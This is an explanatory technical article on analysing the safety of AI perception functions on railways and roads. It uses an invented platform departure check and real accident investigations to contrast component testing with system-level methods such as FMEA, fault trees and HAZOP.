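# System-Level and Component-Level Safety Analysis of AI, Including Human Operators and Attacks Through Them

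## AI safety functions and the people around them

Engineers can examine the safety of an AI model at two levels. At the component level, they test the model on its own against a specification, such as how often it must detect a person in a camera image. At the system level, they examine the whole operation, including the model, other equipment, staff, procedures and surroundings. The difference matters most when the model performs a safety function, a task whose purpose is to prevent or limit harm. On railways and roads, a person often has to act on the model's output before it affects the vehicle. That person may misread the output, overrule it or never receive it. Component-level tests don't cover these possibilities, so they can't establish that the whole operation is safe.

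### The departure check

An invented example, the departure check, illustrates the question. A train stands at a platform with its doors closed. A camera films the gap between train and platform, and an AI model classifies each image as showing a person there or not. When the model detects someone, an alert appears on the handheld screen of a platform attendant, a staff member with safety tasks who does not drive. The attendant looks along the train and gives or withholds permission to depart. The driver starts the train after receiving permission. The system has three other parts. The door interlock is a circuit that blocks traction power until every door has closed and locked. The control centre takes calls from staff when something goes wrong. The rule book sets out what the attendant and the driver must do in normal service, when the camera is out of order and in an emergency.

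All of this exists except the AI model. *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a London station with platform staff, a driver watching camera images, a door interlock, a control room and a rule book. Just after midnight on 24 November 2024, a train's doors closed on a passenger's hand there, and the driver set off without realising. A member of platform staff waved at the driver, but this had no effect. The train dragged the passenger about 12 metres before the staff member and another passenger pulled them free. Later tests found no fault in the doors.

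The list of parts is also a first sketch of the operation's attack surface, which is all the points where an adversary can influence it. An adversary who can deceive the attendant does not need to attack the model.

### Model, system, hazard, accident

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper from the US Department of Transportation, distinguishes an AI function, such as classification, from the AI component, the software or hardware that implements it. An AI-enabled system combines AI components with other parts such as sensors. In the departure check, the model is the trained classifier, the component is the unit that runs it, and the AI-enabled system includes the camera and the alert screen. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) defines an AI system more widely, to include technical artefacts, human agents and institutions.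 Under this definition, the attendant, the driver and the railway company with its rule book are also part of the system. When a supplier calls an AI system safe, it helps to ask which definition the supplier is using, because system-level analysis needs the wider one.

The limits of a safety function are also easy to misjudge. Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, analysed driverless train software for a European research programme. They point out that a safety function may include both detecting a danger and reacting to it, and that engineers cannot easily separate the two. The function of the departure check is to keep the train still while someone is in the gap. The model only detects the danger, and the attendant and the driver have to react to it, so even a perfect score for the model covers only part of the function.

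A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, and an accident is the event in which the harm occurs. Dobbe uses a stricter definition from Nancy Leveson, an influential engineer in this field, in which a hazard is a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case surrounding conditions. In the departure check, one hazard is a train that is free to move while a person is touching it. If the person steps back in time, no accident occurs, but the hazard still existed. Yu and colleagues also define a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, though they add that some fields call hazards faults or errors. That usage is risky because it suggests that there is no hazard if nothing is broken.

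### Where the system ends

The system boundary separates what analysts treat as part of the system from what they treat as its surroundings. Each time analysts widen the boundary of the departure check, they see other dangers.

| Boundary drawn around | Examples of dangers that become visible |
|---|---|
| The model | It misses people in dark clothing |
| The model, camera and alert screen | The lens is dirty; the alert appears after the attendant has given permission |
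| Those parts, the attendant and the driver | The attendant takes a blank screen for a clear platform; the driver misreads a gesture as permission |
| All of these, the interlock, the control centre and the rule book | The interlock allows departure with a coat caught in a door; no rule covers a broken camera |
| All of these, the platform and its passengers | A crowd hides the doors; passengers reach into closing doors and expect them to reopen |

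The last row comes from real accidents. At Ealing Broadway, a waiting room narrowed the platform from about 6.9 metres to as little as 2.6, and passengers leaving the train bunched up beside it. RAIB considers that this crowd may have partly hidden the doors from the driver. The platform still met the minimum width of 2.5 metres, so a check against that standard would have found nothing wrong. The British standards for testing such drivers' cameras also don't require a realistic platform environment, so a camera system could pass on an empty platform. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2026), a digest of its investigations at the platform edge, cites research in which 58% of passengers wrongly believed that obstructed train doors reopen like lift doors.

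Dobbe, following Leveson, recommends drawing the system boundary to include the conditions related to accidents over which the designers have some control. A railway, for example, cannot stop people from hurrying, but it can move a waiting room, rewrite a rule or buy doors with more sensitive edges. STPA, a hazard analysis that starts from the losses an operation must avoid, builds on this idea.

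In practice, the way an organisation divides work among teams often determines what a safety analysis covers. In the European programme, one team analysed the modules that drive the train, while the plan assigned perception and remote driving to other teams. Foreste and colleagues write that someone must still reconcile the results, and that they do not know whether anyone has planned to. Two competent analyses could both miss a danger that arises between detection and reaction.

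### Who does what on an automated train

The European Union's railway agency, ERA (2024), uses "automatic train operation" broadly, for equipment that performs some or all of the duties of a driver or attendant, such as regulating speed, stopping accurately, and working the doors. Railways use grades of automation (GoA) to be more precise. IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), an international standard for urban lines, defines a grade by how operations staff and the system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train.

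The British rail regulator's guidance on unattended trains, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024), reproduces a function-by-function allocation from a related standard. The table below combines that allocation with the staffing that Foreste and colleagues give for each grade.

| Grade | On the train | What staff still do | Who prevents injuries between train and platform |
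|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1, non-automated | Driver | Accelerate, brake, watch the track, see to the doors and start the train, with automatic protection in the background | Staff |
| GoA2, semi-automated | Driver | Start the automatic driving, watch the track, see to the doors, take over in an emergency | Staff |
| GoA3, driverless | Attendant | Sometimes work the doors; handle emergencies and take control if needed | Staff or equipment |
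| GoA4, unattended | Nobody competent to drive | Handle emergencies from the control centre, where equipment does not | Equipment |

Guarding the platform edge is among the last tasks that staff hand over to equipment. At GoA2 the equipment accelerates and brakes the train, but staff remain responsible for anyone caught between train and platform. Foreste and colleagues describe departure at GoA3 as automatic, while under the regulator's table either staff or equipment may ensure that it is safe to start. The Docklands Light Railway in London, driverless since it opened in 1987, roughly corresponds to GoA3, but we can't tell from the grade alone whether staff or equipment checks the gap there.

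A grade also reflects who is responsible, which is different from how much AI is used. According to the regulator's table, technical systems may carry out tasks for which staff remain responsible. In the departure check, for example, the model may do most of the visual checking, but the attendant is still responsible for giving permission and the driver for starting the train, so the railway can install the camera without moving up a grade.

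Trains can also change mode mid-journey. On the Elizabeth line, which serves Ealing Broadway, equipment drives trains between stations in the central section, while the driver closes the doors, checks the platform and starts the train. Westbound trains then switch to manual driving, and Ealing Broadway was the first stop after the switch. RAIB could not establish why the driver closed the doors on people still getting on and off. One possible reason it gives is that the change of mode brought extra tasks, which drew the driver's attention away from the platform.

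### Drivers and remote staff on the road

The SAE J3016 standard rates the automation of road vehicles from Level 0 to Level 5. It covers the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating, braking, and detecting and responding to objects and events. Unlike the rail grades, it does not cover doors or boarding passengers. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver must still perform part of the driving task. From Level 3 upwards, the automated system can perform all of it within the conditions its makers designed it for.

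A supervising driver watches the road from inside the vehicle while the automation steers and brakes, and must step in when it goes wrong. Joshua Brown had this role in May 2016 near Williston, Florida, when a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway and he died. Dobbe recounts that US accident investigators found that the equipment could not identify the crossing truck, and that its design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. The design therefore weakened the human safeguard that the operation relied on when the automation failed.

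Vehicles with nobody at the wheel may rely on people elsewhere. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main roles as J3016 defines them. A remote assistance agent gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The agent might identify an object in the lane or interpret a police officer's hand signal, but the vehicle still steers itself. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving task in real time, including steering and braking. Usage varies outside the standard, and some researchers add a third category, remote intervention, for actions such as releasing a stationary vehicle to set off or ordering a safe stop. The attendant's permission in the departure check resembles that release because it lets a heavy vehicle move without the attendant operating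 the controls.

### Reliability and safety

A part is reliable if it meets its specification, while an operation is safe if it does no unacceptable harm as a whole. Dobbe adopts Leveson's formulation that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

An accident in north London shows why it is not sufficient. According to RAIB's *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Enfield Town station* (2024), a passenger reached the platform less than a second after the driver had commanded the doors to close, and put a hand between them. The doors on that type of train reopen for an object at least 30 mm thick. They did not reopen for the hand, the interlock light came on, and about four seconds later the driver applied power. The train dragged the passenger along the platform until people on board alerted the driver, who stopped it after it had travelled about 60 metres in total.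 The doors and interlock worked correctly when tested.

The investigators asked train operators to recognise the natural limits of human performance and to add engineered safeguards. This seems right, because a design that is safe only if a person never misses a small detail in a camera image requires more reliability than people have. The driver could be counted as a part that failed, since the final check of the images existed to catch a trapped passenger and the driver knew that the light did not rule one out. But the passenger was a small figure in one of nine images, each 7 by 8 centimetres, and the platform edge had been empty when the driver looked a few seconds earlier.

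Staff also read too much into reliable signals. RAIB reports that at Bushey in 2018, a train conductor believed the interlock light showed that nothing was caught in the doors, told a passenger whose arm was trapped to stand clear, and signalled the driver to start. The light meant only that the doors had closed and locked. Staff can misread an AI model's output in the same way. "No person detected" means only that the model found no one in the image, but a busy attendant can easily take it to mean that no one is on the platform.

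An operation can be unreliable but safe. Suppose a door sensor on an unattended GoA4 train keeps reporting an obstruction that is not there. Under the Office of Rail and Road's guidance, both the automatic system and people must be prevented from moving the train until the sensor no longer detects an obstruction and the doors are proved closed. After a set number of failed attempts, an alarm alerts the controllers, and the doors stay open until an authorised person has identified, resolved and recorded the cause. Passengers miss their connections because of the faulty sensor, but the train stays still and so does not drag anyone along the platform.

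Such a train is safe only from that one hazard, since a stationary train faces other dangers. While the train at Ealing Broadway was waiting after the accident, the driver's display showed doors opening on the side away from the platform, next to a line that was open to traffic. The driver feared that a passenger had climbed down and made an emergency call to stop other trains, then checked the track and found nobody.

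## What testing an AI component shows about safety

In a component test of the departure check's model, engineers would collect images of the gap between train and platform, mark every person in them by hand, run the model on the images and count its mistakes. The model passes if it makes few enough. But the railway needs to know whether trains will start with people in the gap, and inferring that from a pass requires several further assumptions.

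### Misses, false alarms and benchmark scores

A detector's miss rate is the share of the people present that it fails to detect. Engineers often report recall instead, the share it does detect. A false alarm is an alert when nobody is there. The detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and engineers choose the minimum score that triggers an alert. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

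Even a low false alarm rate can stop a train often, because the track ahead is almost always clear and nearly every image could trigger a false alarm. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 images would stop the train three or four times an hour. For this reason, Tagiew (2023) argues in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* that false alarms must be much rarer than misses, and adds that many mainline trains can't cancel an emergency stop once it has begun.

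Many benchmarks combine false alerts and missed people into one score, average precision. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and average precision is roughly the average of that share as engineers lower the alert threshold and the model finds more of the people. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) presents the first benchmark suite of this kind for cameras at the front of trains. Its best model had already learned to detect people from a large general collection of photographs, and it scored 54.5 out of 100 for people. After training on railway images, it scored 71.2. Small and partly hidden objects remain hard to detect. The same model scored 39.6 at the easy level and 20.8 at the hard level across all object types, under a stricter rule for how closely it must locate each object.

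A score of 71.2 combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes across every threshold, while a railway would run the model at only one, so the score does not mean that the model misses 29% of people. It is useful for comparing models, and the rise from 54.5 to 71.2 shows how much performance a general-purpose detector loses when it is used on a railway.

Average precision also scores each image separately, but a train approaches an obstacle over many images and needs to detect it early. Tagiew calculates that a train at 130 km/h, braking at 1 m/s², needs 652 metres to stop. A detector that found every stranded car, but only from 300 metres away, would have perfect recall, and the train would still hit the cars. Tagiew therefore proposes plotting the distance at which a system detects a given share of obstacles against its false alarms per hour. Human drivers are a hard standard to define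 and to beat. In one set of measurements that Tagiew collects, they detected a passenger car at a median distance of 300 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night.

### Weather, altered images and stated conditions

An international standard defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to maintain its performance under any circumstances. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues use this definition at the train manufacturer Alstom (*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Engineers cannot test every circumstance, so they pick particular disturbances, such as rain, darkness or blur, and measure how far performance drops.

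Engineers also test adversarial examples, which are images with a small, carefully calculated change that makes the model give a wrong answer. For some models, they can compute a certificate, which guarantees that no change smaller than a certain size to a given image will alter the output. The guarantee applies only to that image and that measure of size, so it doesn't cover a coat over the lens. Progress in making models resist attacks has been slow. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), accuracy under attack on a well-established public benchmark had not risen much above 70%.

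All these figures hold only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a model that inspects welds. Experts specified the image brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way and a shift of at most 5 millimetres. A railway could write similar limits for a platform camera, covering light, crowding and camera height. Any such system also needs a way to detect when conditions fall outside its limits. The National Academies point out that this detector may itself use machine learning, for instance to recognise fog, in which case it will also make mistakes.

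Averages over the whole domain can hide weak spots, because training tends to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes a remedy in which engineers divide the domain into many small sets of conditions and check each separately. For the departure check, one set might be small children on a wet platform at night. This is clearly better than relying on one average, but each set needs enough test cases of its own.

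### One image and a whole encounter

Suppose the camera takes ten images of a person in the gap before the train departs, and the model misses people in 1% of images. If the ten misses were independent, the chance of missing the person every time would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so it would effectively never happen. But a luggage trolley may hide a child in all ten images, so the misses can share a single cause and are not independent.

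A second model could have the same 1% miss rate on single images because it misses one person in 100 in every image of that person and never misses anyone else. It would fail in one encounter out of 100. Its failure rate per encounter, which is the number that matters, is 10¹⁸ times the first model's, but a test on shuffled images would give both models the same score.

A real model may resemble either of the two, depending on why it misses. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) compares two causes of error in automated driving. According to the paper, engineers can treat the error in each image as independent when rain makes a detector misjudge a car's position. When the cause is the way the car's surface reflects light, the problem recurs in every image. On a platform, a dark coat against a dark train would likewise cause a recurring problem.

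*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) makes the simplifying assumption that images are independent, so a detector with 90% recall needs 1.1 images on average to find a person. Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) give reason to doubt that this assumption is good enough. A car following another car avoided more collisions as it detected the other car more often, but only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), which derives limits on the risk from failed detections, treats correlation between observations as the key technical difficulty.

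*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a worked example to show why consecutive missed detections matter. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its tracking software keeps each detected object in memory for a while. The software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more in a row lead to a crash. Fourteen misses scattered over a journey would do no harm.

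The departure check therefore needs a miss rate per encounter. With ten images per encounter, 100,000 test images of people in the gap amount to only 10,000 encounters, and fewer independent ones if the same volunteers posed repeatedly.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model completes n independent encounters without a miss. If its true miss probability is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n and lower when p is larger, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p. The same reasoning works for failures per hour.

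| Claim to support, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 1 encounter in 100 | 300 encounters |
| Misses at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | 30,000 encounters |
| At most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | 3 × 10⁷ hours of operation |

One train running continuously would take about 3,400 years to accumulate thirty million hours. A thousand trains running 20 hours a day would take about four years, and a single failure in that time would raise the required hours by more than half. Strictly speaking, the count of hours also restarts whenever the supplier retrains the model.

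Engineers should check which formula produced a reported bound. Salay and colleagues add a margin of 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N) to a measured miss rate m from N images, for 99% confidence. With 20 misses in 1,000 images, this raises the rate from 2% to about 3.1%. With no misses, the margin is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0% even from 31 images. The 3/n rule is meant for tests with no misses.

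The 10⁻⁷ in the table is a tolerable failure rate, the highest number of dangerous failures per hour that a railway allows for a function. It is the upper limit for safety integrity level (SIL) 3, on a scale from 1 to 4 that sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast such rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and conclude that the models fall short. They are probably right for the stricter levels, but accuracy is measured per case and the tolerable failure rate per hour, so comparing them also requires knowing how often a person is in danger.

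That frequency can change the answer a great deal. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn, a research project on driverless regional trains, considers a 1% chance of failure per encounter an appropriate target. If someone strayed onto the track once in 10,000 hours of running, a 1% failure rate would mean one missed person per million hours. A test of 300 encounters without a failure would support the 1% claim, and a supplier could carry out that test. In favour of a lenient target, they cite research that train drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility. Analysts have not agreed on a target, and component testing cannot determine what it should be.

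### Six channels on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) explores how to meet the 10⁻⁷ target without millions of hours of driving. It assesses a design for unattended freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h on open lines and detect obstacles with cameras alone. The idea is to combine several mediocre detectors into a very good one.

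The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera and processor. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A voter combines their outputs and reports an obstacle if either channel does. Gleirscher and colleagues judged from published figures that no channel available at the time would miss fewer than 2% of obstacles, and they used 4% in their example. If the channels miss obstacles independently, the module misses 4% × 4% = 0.16% of them.

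The paper assumes that an obstacle or a spell of degraded images occurs twice a day, or 2/24 times an hour. One module would then fail dangerously about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, far above the target. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs, but this error does not affect the final result.) The full design has three modules and brakes the train unless all three agree that the track is clear. Its dangerous failure rate is 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is about 1/300 of the target.

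That result is essentially 4% to the sixth power, so it depends almost entirely on the mistakes being independent. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to recognise fog or snow as degraded input, which would stop the train. For the remaining cases, they propose finding the pixels that decided each channel's answer and testing statistically whether the two sets are independent, but they do not report running this test. It is also doubtful whether the test measures the right thing, since two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. The direct way to check for independent mistakes is to count how often both channels miss the same obstacle.

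Even a small weakness shared by all six channels could keep the system from meeting its target. If all six miss the same one obstacle in 1,000, perhaps a person in dark clothing lying between the rails, the dangerous failure rate is at least 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 800 times the target. To meet the target, the six channels would have to miss fewer than about one obstacle in 800,000 together. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes around 2.5 million obstacles with none missed by all six.

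Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest a way to look for blind spots. Engineers would group obstacle images that the network treats alike into classes, draw random images from a large database until every class has turned up, and then estimate how many more draws would expose a class that the network fails to recognise. This gives the search some structure, but a type of obstacle that makes up one image in a million still takes about three million draws to find with 95% confidence, and it can only be found if it is in the database.

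In this design, a false alarm in any one of the six channels is enough to stop the train, so the redundancy makes unnecessary stops more likely. The assessment does not account for this drawback. Its model generates only situations with an obstacle or degraded images, so it yields no false alarm rate.

### Which misses count

All of these calculations treat one missed person as equal to another. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, investigated whether people judge misses that way. In each of three experiments, 33 laypeople watched 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked the people that an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the mistakes. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. They were told that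 its only job was to detect people and that it could not evaluate danger.

In the first experiment, participants gave flawless sequences an average rating of 95. The rating fell to 66 when the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see, and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Position had the largest effect. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person, the rating was 36 if the person was on the track and close to the train, and 82 if the person was far away and clear of the track. The other two experiments produced similar gaps.

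The duration of a miss affected ratings less than it perhaps should have. Participants were more forgiving when a miss lasted for two of the ten images than for three or more, but their ratings did not differ reliably between three images and all ten. They also rated whole sequences lower than the average of the individual images (54 versus 69 for misses in plain sight).

Müller sees the effect of position as a warning for audits. Participants seem to have graded collision avoidance when their task was to grade detection, and professional auditors might do the same. That concern is fair, but the participants were also responding to a real difference in danger that an ordinary miss rate leaves out. Two models for the departure check could each miss one person in 100, but a railway should prefer the one that mostly misses passengers near the back wall to the one that mostly misses passengers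 with a hand in the door. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes this difference in its score. In one street scene, a detector finds five of nine objects without a false alarm, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. The scene still gets a safety score of 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could kill.

The ratings would make poor weights for such a metric because the participants were not railway staff and, as Müller notes, some factors overlapped in the images, with large groups often in dangerous places. Salay and colleagues offer a more principled method, in which analysts start with a dangerous situation, work out which misses in it would lead to harm, and count only those. The analysts must study the operation before they can score the model.

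### From "the model passed" to "the function is safe"

Salay and colleagues found a gap in an earlier template for safety arguments. At the top was an example claim about crashes per million miles, and at the bottom a claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Nothing in between showed how the second number affected the first. A supplier who goes straight from "the model passed" to "the function is safe" leaves a similar gap, and fills it silently with at least five premises:

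1. The test cases match service.
2. The specification is right.
3. Staff and equipment use the output as the test assumed.
4. People do not change their behaviour because of the model.
5. Nobody interferes.

The departure check's tests could stop matching service conditions when the seasons change. Engineers who filmed platforms in June would have few images of dark winter coats, umbrellas or low sun. The National Academies call such a mismatch distribution shift, and find that learned components depend on assumptions about unfamiliar cases that nobody can check before deployment. Bätz and colleagues make a sensible partial check by testing on places that do not appear in the training images. But their images show the driver's view of the line, so even a high score would be weak evidence of performance with a camera pointed at a platform gap. The 3/n rule has the same weakness, since 30,000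 clean encounters in June support a claim only about that month's conditions.

The specification might read "detect a person between train and platform" without making clear whether a hand between two door leaves counts as a person. In the Enfield Town accident, a hand was all there was to detect. With a learned model, the people who label the images decide this, perhaps without realising it. If they draw boxes only around whole bodies, a model that ignores hands will pass the tests. Conventional software checks won't expose the mistake. Thomas and Conrad explain that engineers can't trace a requirement to particular numbers inside a neural network, and that one random input may run most of the program's code, so testing a high share of the code shows very little.

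A component's output can be used under conditions that differ from those of the test. An image that correctly shows an empty gap goes out of date if a passenger runs up a second later. The model's detection threshold can also change after the test. At a station with 400 departures a day, a 2% false alarm rate means eight needless holds a day, and a manager may well ask the supplier to make the model less sensitive. The model then misses more people than it did in the test, but the certificate on file still shows the old miss rate. Salay and colleagues state a similar premise, that their argument holds only if every other part of the vehicle works as designed.

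Operators may change their behaviour even if the model stays the same. An attendant who has learned to trust the screen when it shows no warning may look along the train less carefully, which removes some of the protection the railway had before it bought the camera.

A miss rate does not predict how often a model will fail under deliberate interference, because it is measured on situations as they happen to arise, and an attacker chooses the situation. If one pattern in a million fools the model, it adds almost nothing to the miss rate, but it is enough for an attacker.

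### What system claims need from component tests

Railways still need component tests as well as studies of the whole operation. Salay and colleagues show why by splitting the chance of a crash into three factors: how often a dangerous situation arises, how likely a harmful run of misses is in that situation, and how likely such a run is to end in a crash. Component tests supply the second factor.

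The departure check works the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is in the gap at one departure in 1,000, that the model misses one such person in 100, and that staff overlook one in ten of the people the model misses. One train in a million then starts with a person in the gap. If staff come to rely on the screen and overlook half of the people the model misses, the figure rises to five in a million. The railway needs the model's miss rate to calculate either number and to decide whether to spend money on a better model or a second attendant.

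Estimating image-level miss rates separately from how often dangerous situations arise also saves work when a supplier retrains the model. Engineers have to measure the miss rates again, but they can usually keep the estimates of how often dangerous situations arise.

Engineers can also use component tests to reject a bad model after relatively few trials. If a model misses one person in 100, 300 independent encounters have a 95% chance of exposing at least one miss, so the railway can find the problem before any passenger depends on the camera. Thomas and Conrad expect that good evidence about a single learned component might support a low grade of integrity, and that most safety-critical uses will need further measures, such as a second, dissimilar detector or a check against maps. Engineers who add a second detector still have to measure how often each one misses, and how often both miss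 the same person.

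## Hazard analysis that starts from failures

A component test measures how often a part fails, but not what the failure would do to the railway. Engineers have three long-established methods for working that out: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). All three can cover staff and procedures as well as equipment, and they focus mainly on things that have gone wrong.

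### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start by listing the parts or functions of a system and the ways each could fail, called failure modes. They then trace the effects of each failure mode, first on the part and then on the system around it. Under IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), they may also record causes and rank the failure modes to decide which to treat first. If the ranking includes the severity of the consequences, the method is called failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA).

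The output is usually a table with one row per failure mode. Here is one row for the departure check, set out vertically.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Alert the attendant when someone is in the gap |
| Failure mode | Late: the alert appears four seconds after the image |
| Possible cause | Wireless network congested by a crowd of phones |
| Effect on the screen | Blank while the attendant is deciding |
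| Effect on the departure | The attendant gives permission and the driver starts the train with someone in the gap |
| Severity | One person could die |
| Existing protection | The attendant and the driver may see the person themselves |
| Remedy | Show "checking" until a result less than one second old arrives |

The model correctly detects the person in this row, so a component test would count the image as a success and could not reveal the danger found through the FMEA. Engineers could also write a row for the attendant, such as "gives permission before looking", because IEC applies the method to human action too. However, the standard is general and gives no specific guidance for safety work.

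The table's main weakness is that each row follows a single failure. A late alert and an inattentive attendant have separate rows, and nothing in the format prompts anyone to consider both happening on the same evening. *Safety analysis in a modern railway setting* (Barnatt and Jack, 2018) reviewed the techniques that British rail industry guidance recommends, including FMEA, FMECA and simple ranking tables, and found that only fault trees deal with combinations of risks.

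### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one undesired event, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Engineers connect the causes with logic gates. Under an AND gate, every cause must be present for the event above to happen, while under an OR gate one is enough. A tree for the departure check might look like this, with invented probabilities per departure:

- The train starts with a person in the gap. This requires all three of the following (AND):
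  - A person is in the gap at departure: 1 in 1,000.
  - No alert reaches the attendant in time: about 15 in 1,000. Any one of these is enough (OR):
    - The model misses the person: 10 in 1,000.
    - The alert arrives late: 4 in 1,000.
    - Dirt covers the lens: 1 in 1,000.
  - The attendant and the driver both overlook the person: 1 in 10.

Small probabilities roughly add under an OR gate and multiply under an AND gate. The top event therefore has a probability of 0.001 × 0.015 × 0.1, or 1.5 in a million departures. A perfect model would reduce this only to 0.5 in a million, because the network and the lens could still fail. This calculation would help a railway choose between a better model and a better network.

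Engineers also use the tree to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has three, each made up of a person in the gap, one technical failure and an oversight by staff. A cut set with one event would mean a single failure could cause the accident.

As with redundant detectors, the multiplication is valid only if the events are independent. Low sun could blind the camera and the attendant at the same time, so it belongs in both branches.

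Ericson (1999), in a tutorial on the method, warns that a fault tree is not a hazard analysis. A fault tree shows how a known danger could arise, and it includes only the failures relevant to its top event. The tree above, for example, would not reveal the danger of a fire on the train. Engineers need another way to decide which top events to analyze with a fault tree.

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. NASA was slower to adopt it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early risk calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged NASA from making more such calculations, and the agency relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry began using probabilistic methods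 after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* became a leading guide to building fault trees and calculating their probabilities.

### Hazard and operability studies

HAZOP starts from what the designers intended and looks for departures from it. It comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s, where the intention might be a certain flow through a pipe. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe four steps:

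1. Define the scope and assemble a team of specialists who know the design, operation and maintenance of the system.
2. Divide the system into elements, called nodes, and map the flows between them.
3. Combine guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "part of" with the attributes of each node to generate possible deviations.
4. For each dangerous deviation, record the hazard, its causes and ways to reduce the risk.

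In the departure check, the team could apply the guide words to the flow of alerts to the attendant. "No alert" and "late alert" are failures that an FMEA would also find. "More alerts" is less obvious. If the screen lights up at every departure, the attendant may start to dismiss it. "Part of an alert" might mean that the screen warns of a person but does not show which door, so the attendant looks at the wrong end of the train. The guide words prompt specialists to consider cases they might otherwise skip, but the result still depends on which specialists take part.

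Qi and colleagues extend the method to machine learning, using the example of an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and an object detector. They examine the vehicle, the model's development and the model's internals separately. For the vehicle, "no action" leads to an erratic path, because the current pushes a passive vehicle off course. In development, mislabelled training images lead to low accuracy. They call this a latent hazard because it cannot cause harm until hardware acts on the result. In the departure check, labels that leave out hands would be a latent hazard.

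Qi and colleagues divide the analysis into levels because they consider HAZOP effective for relatively simple systems but often not for complex ones. They must then link the findings across levels, and they describe their method for this as a first attempt.

### A European analysis of driverless trains

The safety analysis by Foreste and colleagues shows how a large project turns lists of failures into software requirements. It covers three modules, with 45 functions in total, for trains at GoA3 and GoA4. The driving module accelerates, brakes and starts the door sequences. The processing module reacts to incidents in place of a driver and an attendant. The repository exchanges data with trackside equipment.

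For each output of each function, the analysts considered five failure modes. The function might do nothing when it should act (omission), act when it should not (commission), act too early, act too late, or act incorrectly. They traced each failure's effect on the function, then the module, and finally the vehicle and the railway. For example, if the function that checks departure conditions acts too early, the driving module may apply power while the doors are open, and the train may move off. A door-opening command sent at the wrong moment can create the same hazard, so the analysts linked the hazard to both functions.

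The team then had to show that each hazard was acceptable. European rules allow three ways to do so: following a code of practice, comparing the design with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. Codes of practice fully covered a few hazards. For example, the team accepts that automatic train protection, which brakes any train that goes too fast, completely controls the danger of speeding, provided that the data entered into it is correct. The team could not use comparison for any hazard, because driverless metros differ too much from mainline railways. It therefore estimated the risk explicitly for most hazards.

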